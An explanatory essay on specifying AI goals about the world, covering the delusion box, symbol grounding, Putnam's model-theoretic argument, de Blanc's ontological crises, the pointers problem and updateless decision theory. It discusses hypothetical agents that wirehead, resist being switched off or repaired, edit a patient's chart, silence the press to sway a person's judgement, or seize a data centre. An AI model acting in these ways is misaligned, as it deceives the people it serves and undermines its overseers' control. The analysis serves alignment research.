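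An agent absorbed in its own delusion could still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. The reward-seeking agent can get full reward from the delusion box for as long as its code survives, so in the simple case they examine, its best strategy is the same as that of an agent that cares only about survival. It would then have a reason to resist anyone who wanted to switch it off or repair it. Ring and Orseau offer most of these results as "arguments" rather than proofs. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had argued earlier that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel.

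### Scoring the model instead of the observations

Hibbard proposes calculating utility in two steps. The agent first uses the record h of its actions and observations to infer a model q of its environment. It then scores what the model implies about the environment:

U(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

Here z is one possible history of the model's internal states, P(z | h, q) is its probability given the record, and u(h, z) is its score.

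In one of Hibbard's two examples, restated here with a lamp, a coin toss every four minutes decides whether the lamp will be on or off until the next toss. A camera shows the lamp on a screen, and each minute the agent guesses the lamp's state for the next minute. The agent can either watch the screen or use a delusion box to put any picture on it.

If the agent watches, it is certain to guess right in three minutes out of four and has an even chance in the other, so its average score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it stays in the box, it no longer knows what the lamp is doing and guesses right half the time. But an agent that scores its guesses against the screen can make the screen match every guess.

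| Choice | Guess scored against the screen | Guess scored against the lamp in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the screen | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Use the delusion box | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent that scores the screen uses the box, but the agent that scores its model of the lamp doesn't. The second agent avoids the box because it needs information, without needing a rule against self-deception, so it is protected only while the information is useful. Once it has seen the result of a toss, it could use the box for the next three minutes without losing anything. Hibbard makes a similar point about environments without chance, in which an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything.

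In his other example, the goal is about something the agent never sees. The agent observes two bits that repeat a sequence of seven steps. Two bits have only four combinations, too few to track a position in a cycle of seven, so the simplest model that fits has a third, hidden bit. The designer can't know in advance what the model will look like, so the goal is to match "the environment variable that is not observed", and the agent searches its model for a variable that fits. At every step the sequence has a 1% chance of being disturbed, so the agent has to keep observing.

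This search can fail because the description may fit nothing in the model, or several things. For the real world, Hibbard suggests goals like "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", which require the agent to recognise both John Smith and health. He expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write workable descriptions. His evidence that such agents avoid self-deception consists of two small examples, but he does prove that an agent of any kind won't change its own utility function under certain assumptions, one of which is that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program.

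Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, applies the idea to himself. He avoids methamphetamine because his model of the world predicts that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and his wife, and he values them now. He adds that the method needs an accurate model. If he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

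*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) examines a closely related kind of utility function and concludes that it does not guarantee against self-deception, because some of these functions may endorse self-deception directly. This could happen in the lamp example, because the screen is also part of the environment and an accurate model includes it. If the designers' description picks out the screen instead of the lamp, the agent will use the box while fully understanding what it is doing.

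An agent that sees the world accurately can still do harm. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) discusses an AI that learns human values and might then change the people it learned them from. If its goal is to satisfy people, it could make them easier to satisfy. Hibbard proposes evaluating the outcome at one time by the values people hold at another, so that changing what people want doesn't improve the AI's score.

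The argument from self-deception is therefore a good reason to prefer a goal about the lamp to a goal about the screen, but both are goals about the world. A theorem prover with an output goal has no use for the delusion box either, because V(y) depends only on the string it returns, and a false message that its proof is correct wouldn't change that string. People who use the delusion box as an argument against mathematical goals confuse a mathematical object with a physical signal that is supposed to represent it.

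### What connects a symbol to a thing?

The argument from reference more directly challenges a goal made only of symbols. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks how the symbols in a computer could mean anything except to the people who use it. A symbol system manipulates tokens by fixed rules based on their shapes. We can interpret the tokens as being about horses or money, but Harnad considers this meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", like the meaning of words in a book.

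Harnad compares the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each word you look up is defined by other words you don't know, so you could keep looking up words forever. If you already speak another language, you might eventually work it out, as people have done with ancient scripts, because you know what people tend to write about. Harnad thinks the task would be impossible if Chinese were your first language, and he believes a purely symbolic AI faces the same task.

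The usual reply was that somebody only has to connect the symbols to the world in the right way. Harnad answered that this underestimates the difficulty, most of which lies in picking out the right things in the world. He proposed that a system should learn a detector for the features that distinguish, say, horses from other things in its sensory input, and then attach the name "horse" to that detector. It could combine such names to define others, for example "a foal is a young horse". He suggested neural networks for learning the features.

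*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad was hopeful about a solution and directed his argument only at symbolic AI, whereas John Searle's earlier Chinese Room argument also targeted neural networks. Opinions still differ on how much of the problem remains. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) reports that Steels has argued it is solved to some extent, but *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) maintains that text is as ungrounded as logical symbols.

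Harnad's solution would help define a goal about the world, but it isn't enough. A detector responds to features of the sensory input, and a good enough picture of a horse produces the same features. If an agent wants there to be horses but its symbol "horse" is connected only to this detector, pictures from a delusion box could satisfy it. Its goal also has to distinguish the horse from its image, as Hibbard's agent does with the lamp and the screen.

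### One theory with two models

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Models and Reality* (1980) that even a complete and true theory of the world wouldn't determine what its words refer to. His argument uses what logicians call models. A model of a theory is a set of things and an assignment of the theory's words to them that together make every sentence of the theory true.

Suppose the world contains only Tabby, a cat, and Rex, a dog, and our theory has four sentences:

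1. There is a cat and there is a dog.
2. Nothing is both a cat and a dog.
3. Every cat purrs and no dog purrs.
4. Every dog barks and no cat barks.

| Word | What it applies to in model A | What it applies to in model B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | Tabby | Rex |
| dog | Rex | Tabby |
| purrs | Tabby | Rex |
| barks | Rex | Tabby |

All four sentences are true in both models. In model B, "cat" applies to the dog, but so does "purrs", so "every cat purrs" is still true. Adding more sentences doesn't rule out model B. If we add "every dog is bigger than every cat", model B can assign "bigger than" to the pair in which Tabby comes first and Rex second. In general, we can swap any things in the world without making a true sentence false, as long as we adjust every word to match. PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument* gives an example in which "cat" applies to cherries.

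Putnam argues that observation doesn't fix what all our words apply to, although it seems easy to rule out model B by listening, since Tabby purrs and Rex doesn't. For the sake of argument, he first lets observation fix words like "red" and "touches" for everything we can observe, and says that words for unobservable things, such as electrons, still have several interpretations. He then supposes that observation fixes only our sensations, in which case even "cat" and "dog" can vary in what they apply to.

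A computer seems to be in the second situation. Suppose its microphone registers a rumble, and we add the sentence "cats cause the rumble" to its theory. In Model B, the rumble can stay the same and "causes" can be assigned to the pair of Rex and the rumble, which makes the new sentence true. Putnam therefore calls a causal theory of reference "just adding more theory". He also mentions the idea that the brain works like a computer with an internal language. He asks how a program's symbols come to apply to anything outside the computer if the program refers only to what is inside it.

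Critics make the good reply that "cat" is connected to Tabby because she actually causes the rumble, not because the theory contains a sentence about causes. Reinterpreting the word "causes" doesn't make Rex purr. Putnam objects that the world doesn't determine how our language is interpreted. His objection may be a real problem for some philosophical accounts of truth, but an engineer who wants to know whether a machine's internal states track Tabby can move her out of the room and see how those states change.

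Putnam thought it absurd that "cat" might refer to dogs, and PhilPapers explains that he used this result to refute metaphysical realism, the view that the world is as it is regardless of how anyone takes it to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) presents the argument as a dilemma for realists, who must accept either that a theory that passes every conceivable test could still be false or that words like "cat" are massively indeterminate. Putnam's own solution in 1980 was that understanding a language is knowing how to use it and verify its sentences, with no further step of choosing an interpretation. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* report that he eventually rejected the argument.

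The argument also applies to mathematics, where it began. The usual axioms of set theory imply that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, so even an infinite list couldn't contain them all. But by the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem, if these axioms have any model, they have one whose members could all go on such a list. Putnam concludes that the axioms don't single out the sets mathematicians have in mind, and that some questions the axioms leave open may have no definite answer.

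This matters less for the mathematical goals that researchers propose, since a given string is a valid proof either in every model of basic arithmetic or in none. Swapping the objects that play the role of numbers also makes no difference to anyone, because all the relations between them stay the same. Swapping cats and dogs does matter, because if you want your cat fed and a machine feeds the dog, your cat is still hungry, even if some interpretation makes "the cat has eaten" true. A goal about the world has to be about particular things, and adding more theory cannot ensure this by itself.

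### Is a utility function only mathematics?

In 2012, a forum commenter raised an objection to world-directed goals. He distinguished utility as economists use it, to predict what people will do, from the utility function inside a machine. The machine's utility function is a mathematical function that takes in a description of the world, and it refers to real things only if we interpret it that way. A capable system that maximised such a function would tamper with the function's inputs and so deceive itself. He thought that maximising something in the actual world might be logically impossible for an agent that is part of that world, or might at least require major advances in philosophy.

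Hibbard accepts part of this. He says that utility can't be calculated from the actual state of the environment, and he specifies that the hidden bit in his agent's utility function is the one in the agent's model, so the function is defined over the model rather than over things in the world.

An agent can choose plans by calculating a mathematical function without having a reason to tamper with its own beliefs. Suppose an agent wants a lamp to be on, and considers writing "on" into the memory cell that holds its belief about the lamp. If it scores the plan by the state its current model predicts for the lamp, the plan gains nothing, because changing the cell doesn't affect the lamp. If it scores the plan by what the cell will contain, the plan scores very well. Both kinds of agent calculate a mathematical function, and both could have a variable named "lamp", but only the first has a reason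 to keep its camera clean and its memory accurate. They differ in what they do, regardless of how anyone reads their code.

If the commenter's argument relied only on what is inside the machine, it would also imply that people can't have goals about things in the world. There are no dogs in Hibbard's brain, but he looks after his dogs. His beliefs are about them partly because he checks on them and corrects himself when he is wrong. An agent that keeps correcting its model of a lamp has at least a simple version of the same connection.

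Model-based utility leaves two problems unsolved. The first is that the agent's memory and processor are physical objects, and Hibbard acknowledges that his framework doesn't include them. It assumes that the agent evaluates its plans as intended and that nothing corrupts the evaluation. The second problem is choosing the right variable. Suppose a hospital AI learns from thousands of cases in which the patient was healthy exactly when the chart recorded it. "John Smith is healthy" might then match the variable for his chart. The AI would know exactly how ill he was and have no wish to deceive itself, but it would still have a reason to edit the chart. Even if the right variable were chosen, it might be missing from a better model that the AI later adopts.

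## What happens to a goal about the world when the AI's model of the world changes?

Suppose designers do find the variable for John Smith's health in an AI's model and attach the AI's goal to it. If the AI later adopts a better model that has no such variable, its utility function has nothing to score. This is probably the most serious difficulty for goals about the world. An AI whose goal is to return a valid proof doesn't have this problem, because the definition of a proof contains no physics. The AI could change all its beliefs about physics without changing the value of any string.

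To study this problem in isolation, Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* describes an AI with a deliberately simple goal, turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, and it counts as diamond while it is covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way. A one-carat diamond contains about 10^22 carbon atoms, so each year it exists adds about 10^22 atom-years.

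Diamond is the example because it seems easy to define, not because anyone thinks a universe of diamond would be good. A goal such as "health" or "happiness" would bring in disputes about what those words mean. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* makes the task easier still by giving the AI unlimited computing power and no rivals like itself, but still calls writing a program that maximizes diamond a very difficult open problem.

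But protons and bonds are items in a model. Suppose the AI starts with a model like a chemistry program's, which lists every atom with its position and bonds. Its utility function counts the carbon atoms in the list that have four carbon neighbours. Then the AI discovers that quantum field theory predicts its observations better. The new model describes fields that extend through space and has no list of atoms. If the utility function has nothing to count, it returns 0 for every history, and the AI becomes indifferent between them, like the AI whose utility was the truth of the Riemann hypothesis. If it counts whatever most resembles the old list, it might count the atoms in a detailed simulation of a diamond. The AI could keep the old model to preserve its goal, but then it would understand physics less well than it could.

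Even a small revision to physical theory can matter to an optimiser that applies definitions literally. A chemist in 1900 might have defined a carbon atom as one with an atomic weight of 12, which excludes carbon-13, about 1% of natural carbon. The chemist would have considered this unimportant. An AI that applied the definition strictly would count an atom as diamond only if it and its four neighbours were all carbon-12, which is true of about 95% of the atoms in a natural diamond, and it would have a reason to replace the carbon-13 atoms. Arbital's definition avoids this by allowing any number of neutrons, but only because its writer already knew about neutrons.

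### De Blanc's map between two models

De Blanc (2011) coined the term "ontological crisis" for such an event in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms, but the agent then learns quantum physics. Defining the goal in terms of observations, as AIXI does with its reward, could avoid the problem because the set of possible observations stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this approach because the agent may manipulate its reward signal, as agents with a delusion box do.

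His own method works for models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent makes an observation. For each act x, a table T^x gives the probabilities of the next state given the previous one. Another table, A, gives the probabilities of the observations given the current state. The old and new models have different states but the same acts and observations.

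The agent has a utility function U₀ on the old states and needs one on the new states. De Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each new state s to a set of probabilities over old states. The new utility function is then

U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U₀(t)

where the sum runs over the old states t. If φ sends a new state to an old state worth 1 with probability 0.7 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.3, the new state is worth 0.7.

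To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map, ψ, from old states back to new ones, and asks how well each model can stand in for the other. Take a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the effect of an act there and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar observations. The best pair of maps is the one that minimises

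Σ [D(T₁^x ‖ ψT₀^xφ) + D(T₀^x ‖ φT₁^xψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where the sum runs over the acts x. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a penalty for using approximate probabilities in place of the right ones. If the right answer is a single state, the penalty is −ln q, where q is the probability that the approximation gives to that state. The names of the states play no part in this, which makes sense because the states of a learned model don't come with names that a person could read.

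De Blanc tries the method on a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It believes the corridor has four squares, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers there are five. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step. The map below was the best result of ten runs. The last column shows what the map would do to a different goal, standing in the second square from the left.

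| New square | Old square, according to φ | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted to stand at the right end still does, as most people would expect. φ splits new square 3 almost evenly between old squares 2 and 3, which is a hedge between steps to the right and steps to the left. A step to the right from new square 3 leads to new square 4. In the old model, the agent starts in square 2 or 3 and moves to square 3 or 4. The map back sends old square 3 to new square 4 with a probability of 0.715, and old square 4 always to new square 5, so the correct answer gets a probability of 0.503 × 0.715, or about 0.36, and the penalty is about 1.02. If φ sent new square 3 entirely to old square 2, this penalty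 would fall to about 0.34. But a step to the left would then lead to old square 1 and back to new square 1, while the agent actually ends up in new square 2. The correct answer would have a probability of almost zero, and the penalty would be very large.

### Where the method gives an arbitrary answer

The hedge makes sense for prediction, but it is hard to see why it should determine what anything is worth. An agent that wanted to stand in old square 2 would now value the middle square at 0.503 because of how de Blanc's penalties trade off against each other. The difference between 0.503 and 0.496 means nothing, because the corridor is symmetrical and the mirror image of this pair of maps has exactly the same score. The program also got stuck at several other local optima, and an agent that stopped at one could end up with different utilities.

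The sensible answer for the right end also depends on a choice about how to describe the goal. In the old corridor, the right end was three steps from the left end, so U₀ could have stood for either description. In the new corridor, the two descriptions refer to different squares. De Blanc mentions that the agent might stand one step from the right end, though he thinks this stretches plausibility. That square would be correct if the designers wanted the agent there because of a power socket three steps from the left wall, but U₀ doesn't include their reason.

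A smaller example leads to an exact tie. A lamp in a sealed room is either on or off, and a switch outside toggles it. The agent wants the lamp to be on but never sees it. It then adopts a new model with two states, X and Y, in which the switch changes X to Y and Y to X. The models match perfectly, with a total penalty of zero, whether φ sends X to "on" and Y to "off" or X to "off" and Y to "on". The first map gives X a utility of 1 and the second gives it 0, and the program would return whichever map was closer to its random starting point.

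This is the same problem as Putnam's exchange of cats and dogs, but here a machine has to act on the result. The agent might remember that the lamp was on when somebody sealed the room, which would resolve the ambiguity. De Blanc's criterion can't use this memory because it compares only the rules of the two models, not the agent's beliefs about the current state.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, says it would take too much computation for large models, and offers it as a way to start a discussion. In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that the crisis is several problems of different difficulty. Sometimes the new model only adds detail, as when physicists explained atoms by smaller particles. De Blanc's map φ works well when many new states correspond to one old state, because it can send them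 all there. In other cases, the old and new concepts may not correspond at all, or the goal may turn out to refer to nothing, like an instruction to find a sister who doesn't exist. Pärnpuu also notes that programmers in 2016 could still avoid the problem by fixing the representation themselves or controlling how it changed. That is much harder with a large trained network, because nobody writes its internal variables.

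The history of physics gives some reason to think a goal can survive a change of model. After physicists adopted quantum mechanics, thermostats still worked and jewellers still agreed about which stones were diamonds. Quantum mechanics has to reproduce the successes of the older physics, so it contains patterns that behave like atoms. Physicists could find those patterns because they understood both theories, but an AI's designer needs a general procedure that finds them in a new model nobody has read. The risk that a concept won't carry over to a new model led Leake to build QACI around a file instead.

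### Two models at the same time

In de Blanc's examples, a single agent changes its model of the world. The same difficulty arises when an AI is supposed to serve a person's values but has a different model of the world from that person. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth considered this the main conceptual barrier to alignment. He took the name from posts by another researcher, Abram Demski.

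People value things like trees, friends and their children's health, but their eyes only receive light. They infer the rest, so these things are latent variables in their world models. But as with Nozick's machine, people want the actual thing and not just the belief that they have it. To state the difference formally, let Z be the latent variables in a person's model and u(Z) how good they are. Let D be everything the person observes. After observing D, the person estimates the value of the world as

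û(D) = E[u(Z) | D]

where the expectation uses the person's own beliefs. An AI that chooses an act a could try to maximise either of two quantities:

E[u(Z) | a] (the expected utility of the thing itself)

E[û(D) | a] (the expected value of the person's estimate)

Wentworth's example is an AI that shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. The person would hate this but doesn't notice it in the pictures. In a few other worlds, mass graves appear in news photographs, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that people mind a genocide only when it makes the news.

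In an example with invented numbers, u is 1 if there is no massacre and 0 if there is one. The person thinks that a massacre has a 10% probability and that the press would report it 90% of the time. If no report appears, the person lowers the probability of a massacre to 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1.1%, and û is 0.989. If a report does appear, û is 0.

| The AI's act | Massacre | Press report | Expected u | Expected û |
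|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | 9% | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Halve the risk of a massacre | 5% | 4.5% | 0.950 | 0.945 |
| Silence the press | 10% | 0% | 0.900 | 0.989 |

An AI that maximises u halves the risk, while one that maximises û silences the press. The two columns agree in the first row because the person's beliefs about massacres and the press are correct in that case, and an ideal reasoner's estimates are right on average. The columns differ most when the AI changes the evidence without the person's knowledge. A person who knew that the AI had silenced the press would learn nothing from the lack of reports and would go back to 0.9.

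Wentworth argues that having the AI describe its possible acts for a person to rank works only if the person can foresee every consequence of an act, has an accurate model of the world, and can represent the act in that model. A medieval farmer, for example, couldn't have ranked proposals for genetic engineering.

The AI should clearly maximise u and not û. But the table applies only if the AI's model contains a variable for massacres that matches the person's, and the pointers problem is how to find such variables. The function u takes Z as its input, and Z exists only in the person's model. If the AI uses that model, it predicts the world less well than it could, but if it uses its own, u may have no input. Wentworth says that asking whether his values are "actually being satisfied" is a type error, a programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input.

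The person's behaviour can't supply the missing information. Suppose Anna cares about Z, while Ben cares only about what he observes and does. For each combination of observations and acts, Ben's utility equals Anna's expected value of u(Z) given that combination. They always make the same choices, so we can't tell from those choices which of them cares about the world. We also can't tell how much they value the happiness of strangers whom they can't affect.

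Some readers denied that people care about the thing itself. One wrote that he wants his friend to be happy, rather than to fake it perfectly, only because the illusion would eventually break and upset him. In a later review of his own post, Wentworth described a case this doesn't explain, in which you pay someone to engrave your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. You would mind if they left your name off, even though you would never find out.

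### Would it help if the AI understood what we mean?

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, suggested in the comments that a very capable AI would understand English well enough for people to identify the right variables just by describing what they want. Wentworth answered that the variables may exist in the AI, but people still need a way to make the AI act on them. Suppose designers train an AI to get a person to press a button, and the person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion generator. The AI may know exactly what the person wants but still deliver a design whose side effects appear only after the button is pressed. Ngo considered this a separate "motivation problem". He argued that a human and an alien could talk about happiness until they both meant the same thing by it, and the alien might still not care whether humans are happy. He thought it would be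 odd to say in that case that the two hadn't worked out what the word refers to.

Ngo's distinction seems useful because evidence about one part isn't evidence about the other. Adam Shimi objected that even understanding is not guaranteed. An AI's concept of "fusion generator" might cover whatever produces fusion most efficiently, while the human concept includes safety features. Another commenter pointed out that an AI could predict everything people say about generators without its concept picking out the same things in the world. Language models have made Ngo's assumption look much more plausible than it did in 2020. As a later commenter put it, if you ask a robot with a language model to pass the butter, it passes the butter on the table, not butter further away. This is good evidence about ordinary cases, but weaker evidence about cases where a system changes its model a great deal or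 searches for extreme ways to satisfy a request.

Charlie Steiner, who has written a series of posts on modelling human values, doubted that there is a single correct function u to find. He compared human values to fractions that approximate π. The fraction 22/7 is easy to remember and 355/113 is more accurate, but neither is the one true approximation. Likewise, there are many ways to describe a person's values, and they suit different purposes. Wentworth replied with the example of a robot that he has programmed with a utility function. You could describe the robot at the level of its circuits or its code and attribute different goals to it, but it is still clear what "the utility function I programmed" refers to. So a phrase isn't ambiguous just because the thing it's about can be described in many ways. The comparison helps less with people, though, because nobody wrote down a utility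 function for them, and "what Anna values" may be vague.

Vanessa Kosoy reviewed the post and judged the question important but not very new, because it closely resembles de Blanc's. Her main criticism was that Wentworth assumes a person has a fixed model of the world, whereas real people learn. She proposed starting from an "ontological model", which contains the things a person values but only partly specifies the laws that govern them. Every hypothesis about the world must come with an interpretation, a map ι from its states to those of the ontological model. If r is the utility function on the ontological model, a state s is worth r(ι(s)).

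This is the same calculation as de Blanc's, but the map comes first. An agent of this kind can't adopt quantum physics and only then have to work out what counts as an atom, because it only considers versions of quantum physics that include a rule for finding atoms. In the lamp example, "X means on" and "Y means on" would be two separate hypotheses, and the agent could be unsure between them and use its memory to decide, which is better than picking one at random. The drawback is that the ontological model never changes, so designers have to choose it well, and the agent can't accept a theory in which nothing corresponds to atoms. Kosoy also says it isn't clear what such an agent could be sure of learning when two hypotheses predict the same observations.

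### Depression as a convenient fiction

A latent variable in a person's model of the world can be useful even if it doesn't correspond to any single thing. Abram Demski gives the example of depression in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021). People talk about depression as a hidden condition that causes a set of symptoms, but many psychologists think there is no hidden cause and the symptoms reinforce one another, as when poor sleep causes fatigue and fatigue keeps people from seeing friends. The model with a hidden cause is simpler, which makes it easier to think with even if the other model is correct. With five symptoms, it needs five links, while a model that links every pair of symptoms needs ten.

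Suppose people could only understand the simple model, and an AI had only the detailed one. People ask the AI to eliminate depression, but its model has no variable for depression. Demski warns against the AI setting out to convince people that depression is gone, and against it falling back on the simple model, since it would then waste what it knows about treating the symptoms.

Demski also has doubts about translating between the two models, which is how he reads Wentworth's approach. There may be no good translation, and an AI that always uses the best one available will sometimes use a terrible one. He suggests testing instead whether people believe that the AI's estimates track the thing they care about, even if they don't understand how. For example, you might trust a psychiatrist who won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression to judge how depressed somebody is, even when you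 disagree with her and couldn't follow the theory.

For example, suppose half the people in a clinic are depressed. You think you are right about who is depressed 70% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and your mistakes are independent of the AI's. When you disagree, the AI is right about 79% of the time (0.27 / 0.34), so you should want it to follow its own estimate. If designers had trained it to agree with you, it would be right only 70% of the time. The AI's estimates should therefore be judged against the truth, as your model represents it, rather than against your opinion.

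Demski had already argued in a comment on Wentworth's post that an AI should rely on people's beliefs as well as their values. If an AI with a perfect copy of your utility function believes that the Moon is made of blue cheese, and you have no reason to trust this belief, you won't trust its plans either. But people's beliefs about whom to trust can be wrong, and an AI may be able to influence them. Demski partly answers this by saying he means the beliefs people would endorse on reflection, but someone must again define that reflection, which was the hard part of QACI and of Christiano's proposal.

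### What to want when there are no ghosts

Wentworth also asks what an AI should do if a person wants ghosts to be happy but ghosts don't exist. Several readers saw no problem, because nobody has to make nonexistent ghosts happy, and an AI that tried anyway would waste some effort and do little harm. One reader suggested that the AI could do whatever would please ghosts if they were real.

Demski therefore makes the example harder by supposing that you and almost everyone you know try to please the ghosts of your ancestors, and that this is your main reason for being honest, working hard and not murdering your relatives. Learning that ghosts don't exist would then matter a great deal. This still wouldn't be a problem for an AI that could predict how you would change your mind, so Demski adds that you wouldn't trust your own reaction. You know that you would eventually settle on some new way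 of life, but you can't tell in advance whether it would be a good one.

He describes three possible reactions. You could stop believing in ghosts and keep your values. You could drop every value you had justified by ghosts, which would leave you with physical pleasure, beauty and dancing, but without much concern for truth, family or hard work. Or you could try to work out which values you would have had anyway and which the belief in ghosts had distorted.

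An AI that uses a simple expected-utility calculation makes this choice without anyone noticing. Suppose your utility is 10G + C, where G is 1 if the ghosts approve of what you do and C is 1 if you are comfortable. Telling an awkward truth pleases the ghosts and scores 10, while a convenient lie keeps you comfortable and scores 1. If there are no ghosts, G is always 0, so the truth scores 0 and the lie still scores 1. An AI that puts the new fact into the old formula will advise you to lie. This is the second reaction, probably the one most people would like least.

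Demski concludes that a person in this position should want help with philosophy, and wouldn't want an AI to treat their first reaction as their true values. This seems right for the extreme case, but real people may rarely be in it. A commenter on his post pointed out that most of what makes people protect their families has nothing to do with ghosts, even if they mention ghosts when asked why. Pärnpuu similarly observes that someone may object to stealing because they have been a victim of it, dislike dishonesty and fear the police, so losing one of these reasons changes little. If so, the formula 10G + C is wrong because it is based only on the person's explanation, which leaves out some of their values. An AI that learned values mainly from what people say could make the same mistake.

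### Moving a value to its nearest counterpart

Another proposal is to move the value to the closest thing that does exist. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* discusses someone who asks a question about souls. You could explain at length that souls aren't what they really care about and introduce moral patienthood, the property of having interests that count morally. Or you could answer "yes" or "no" to the question they were trying to ask, and shift their attention to the better concept later if they want to know more.

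This is what a good doctor does when a patient complains of "bad nerves", and it works because the doctor can guess what is bothering the patient. But "closest" depends on what people used the concept for. Somebody who asks whether their dog has a soul may want to know whether it can suffer, in which case moral patienthood is a good substitute, or whether they will see the dog again after they die, in which case it isn't. For ancestral ghosts, the nearest counterpart might be the memory of the dead, the wishes they had while alive, or the approval of older relatives, and these can lead to different decisions. De Blanc's penalty is one exact measure of closeness, but it measures how well two models predict each other, which isn't always what people care about.

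Wentworth expects that a general method for matching concepts is possible, largely because he thinks different learning systems tend to arrive at the same ones. He accepts that it would fail in cases like ghosts, and would want it to report an error there instead of returning a wrong match, so that people could decide for themselves. This would be much better than a method that always returns a match, and de Blanc's penalty could serve as a crude alarm. It would probably go off for the middle square of the corridor, where the match is poor, but it would not go off for the lamp, where the wrong match and the right one both have a penalty of zero.

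## Is a goal about the world itself a goal about a mathematical object?

De Blanc's penalty compares two models of a lamp, not a model with the lamp itself. Everyone in that discussion assumed that the world is separate from the mathematics that describes it, so a goal about the world needs some link between the two. Some theories of rational choice cast doubt on this assumption. In one of them, the universe is a program, and making diamonds means getting that program to run in a certain way. If so, "make diamonds" and "return a valid proof" are both goals about mathematical objects, and the dispute may rest on a false distinction.

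### Worlds as programs

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes what later became known as updateless decision theory. Dai asks readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and an input, X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and it must return a string, Y. Any program that calls S with the input X will receive Y and continue running with it. The choice of Y also affects programs that never call S but contain something logically tied to it, such as a subroutine that always returns the first bit of S's output. If the AI has preferences about how these programs run, it can choose Y to satisfy them.

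Dai treats the physical universe as one more program, which runs S as a subroutine. A program's execution history is the full record of its steps. The designers give the AI a list of programs P1, P2, … that it cares about and a utility function on their histories E1, E2, …. The AI then returns the string Y with the highest

Σ P_Y(E1, E2, …) · U(E1, E2, …)

where P_Y is the probability of a combination of histories if S returns Y on input X. These probabilities are about mathematics, because a program's code already settles its history and the AI is only unsure how the calculation turns out. The goal still isn't useless like the goal of making the Riemann hypothesis true, because these histories depend on what the AI returns.

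Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging, a puzzle Vladimir Nesov had introduced five months earlier, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. A predictor called Omega tosses a coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the AI for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the AI $10,000 only if it predicts that the AI would have paid after heads. We can treat the two results as two programs with a weight of 0.5 each. The AI starts with $100, its utility is its final balance, and Omega is never wrong.

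| What S returns after heads | Balance in the heads program | Balance in the tails program | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An ordinary agent that saw heads would dismiss the tails program as something that didn't happen, and keep its money. Dai's AI pays because it still cares about the tails program, which contains a prediction of the output the AI is choosing. Paying is better as long as Omega's predictions are right more than 50.5% of the time.

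Dai later revised the theory so that the AI chooses a complete plan instead of a single output. As McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes it, the AI considers every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs and calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where M(f, E) is the probability of the histories E if the AI follows f. It finds the best mapping before looking at its input, and then returns whatever that mapping prescribes. This helps when copies have to coordinate. If one copy receives the input 1 and another receives 2, and they succeed only by returning different letters, a single plan can assign A to one and B to the other.

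This kind of goal is mathematical by the test from the chess example, since none of its terms refers to a physical thing. Editing a file doesn't alter P, the program that represents the universe. The edit is a step in P's history, and it is there because S returned the command to make it. But the AI behaves like any agent with a goal about the world. If U favours histories in which a proof gets onto a laboratory's disk, the AI has the same reason as an AI with a record goal to seize a data centre.

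So a goal isn't necessarily safe just because it is mathematical. The theorem prover with a fixed budget had no reason to seize anything because its utility depended on a computation that didn't include a data centre. The hope that mathematical goals will be safe depends on the computation leaving out such things, and a universe-program includes them.

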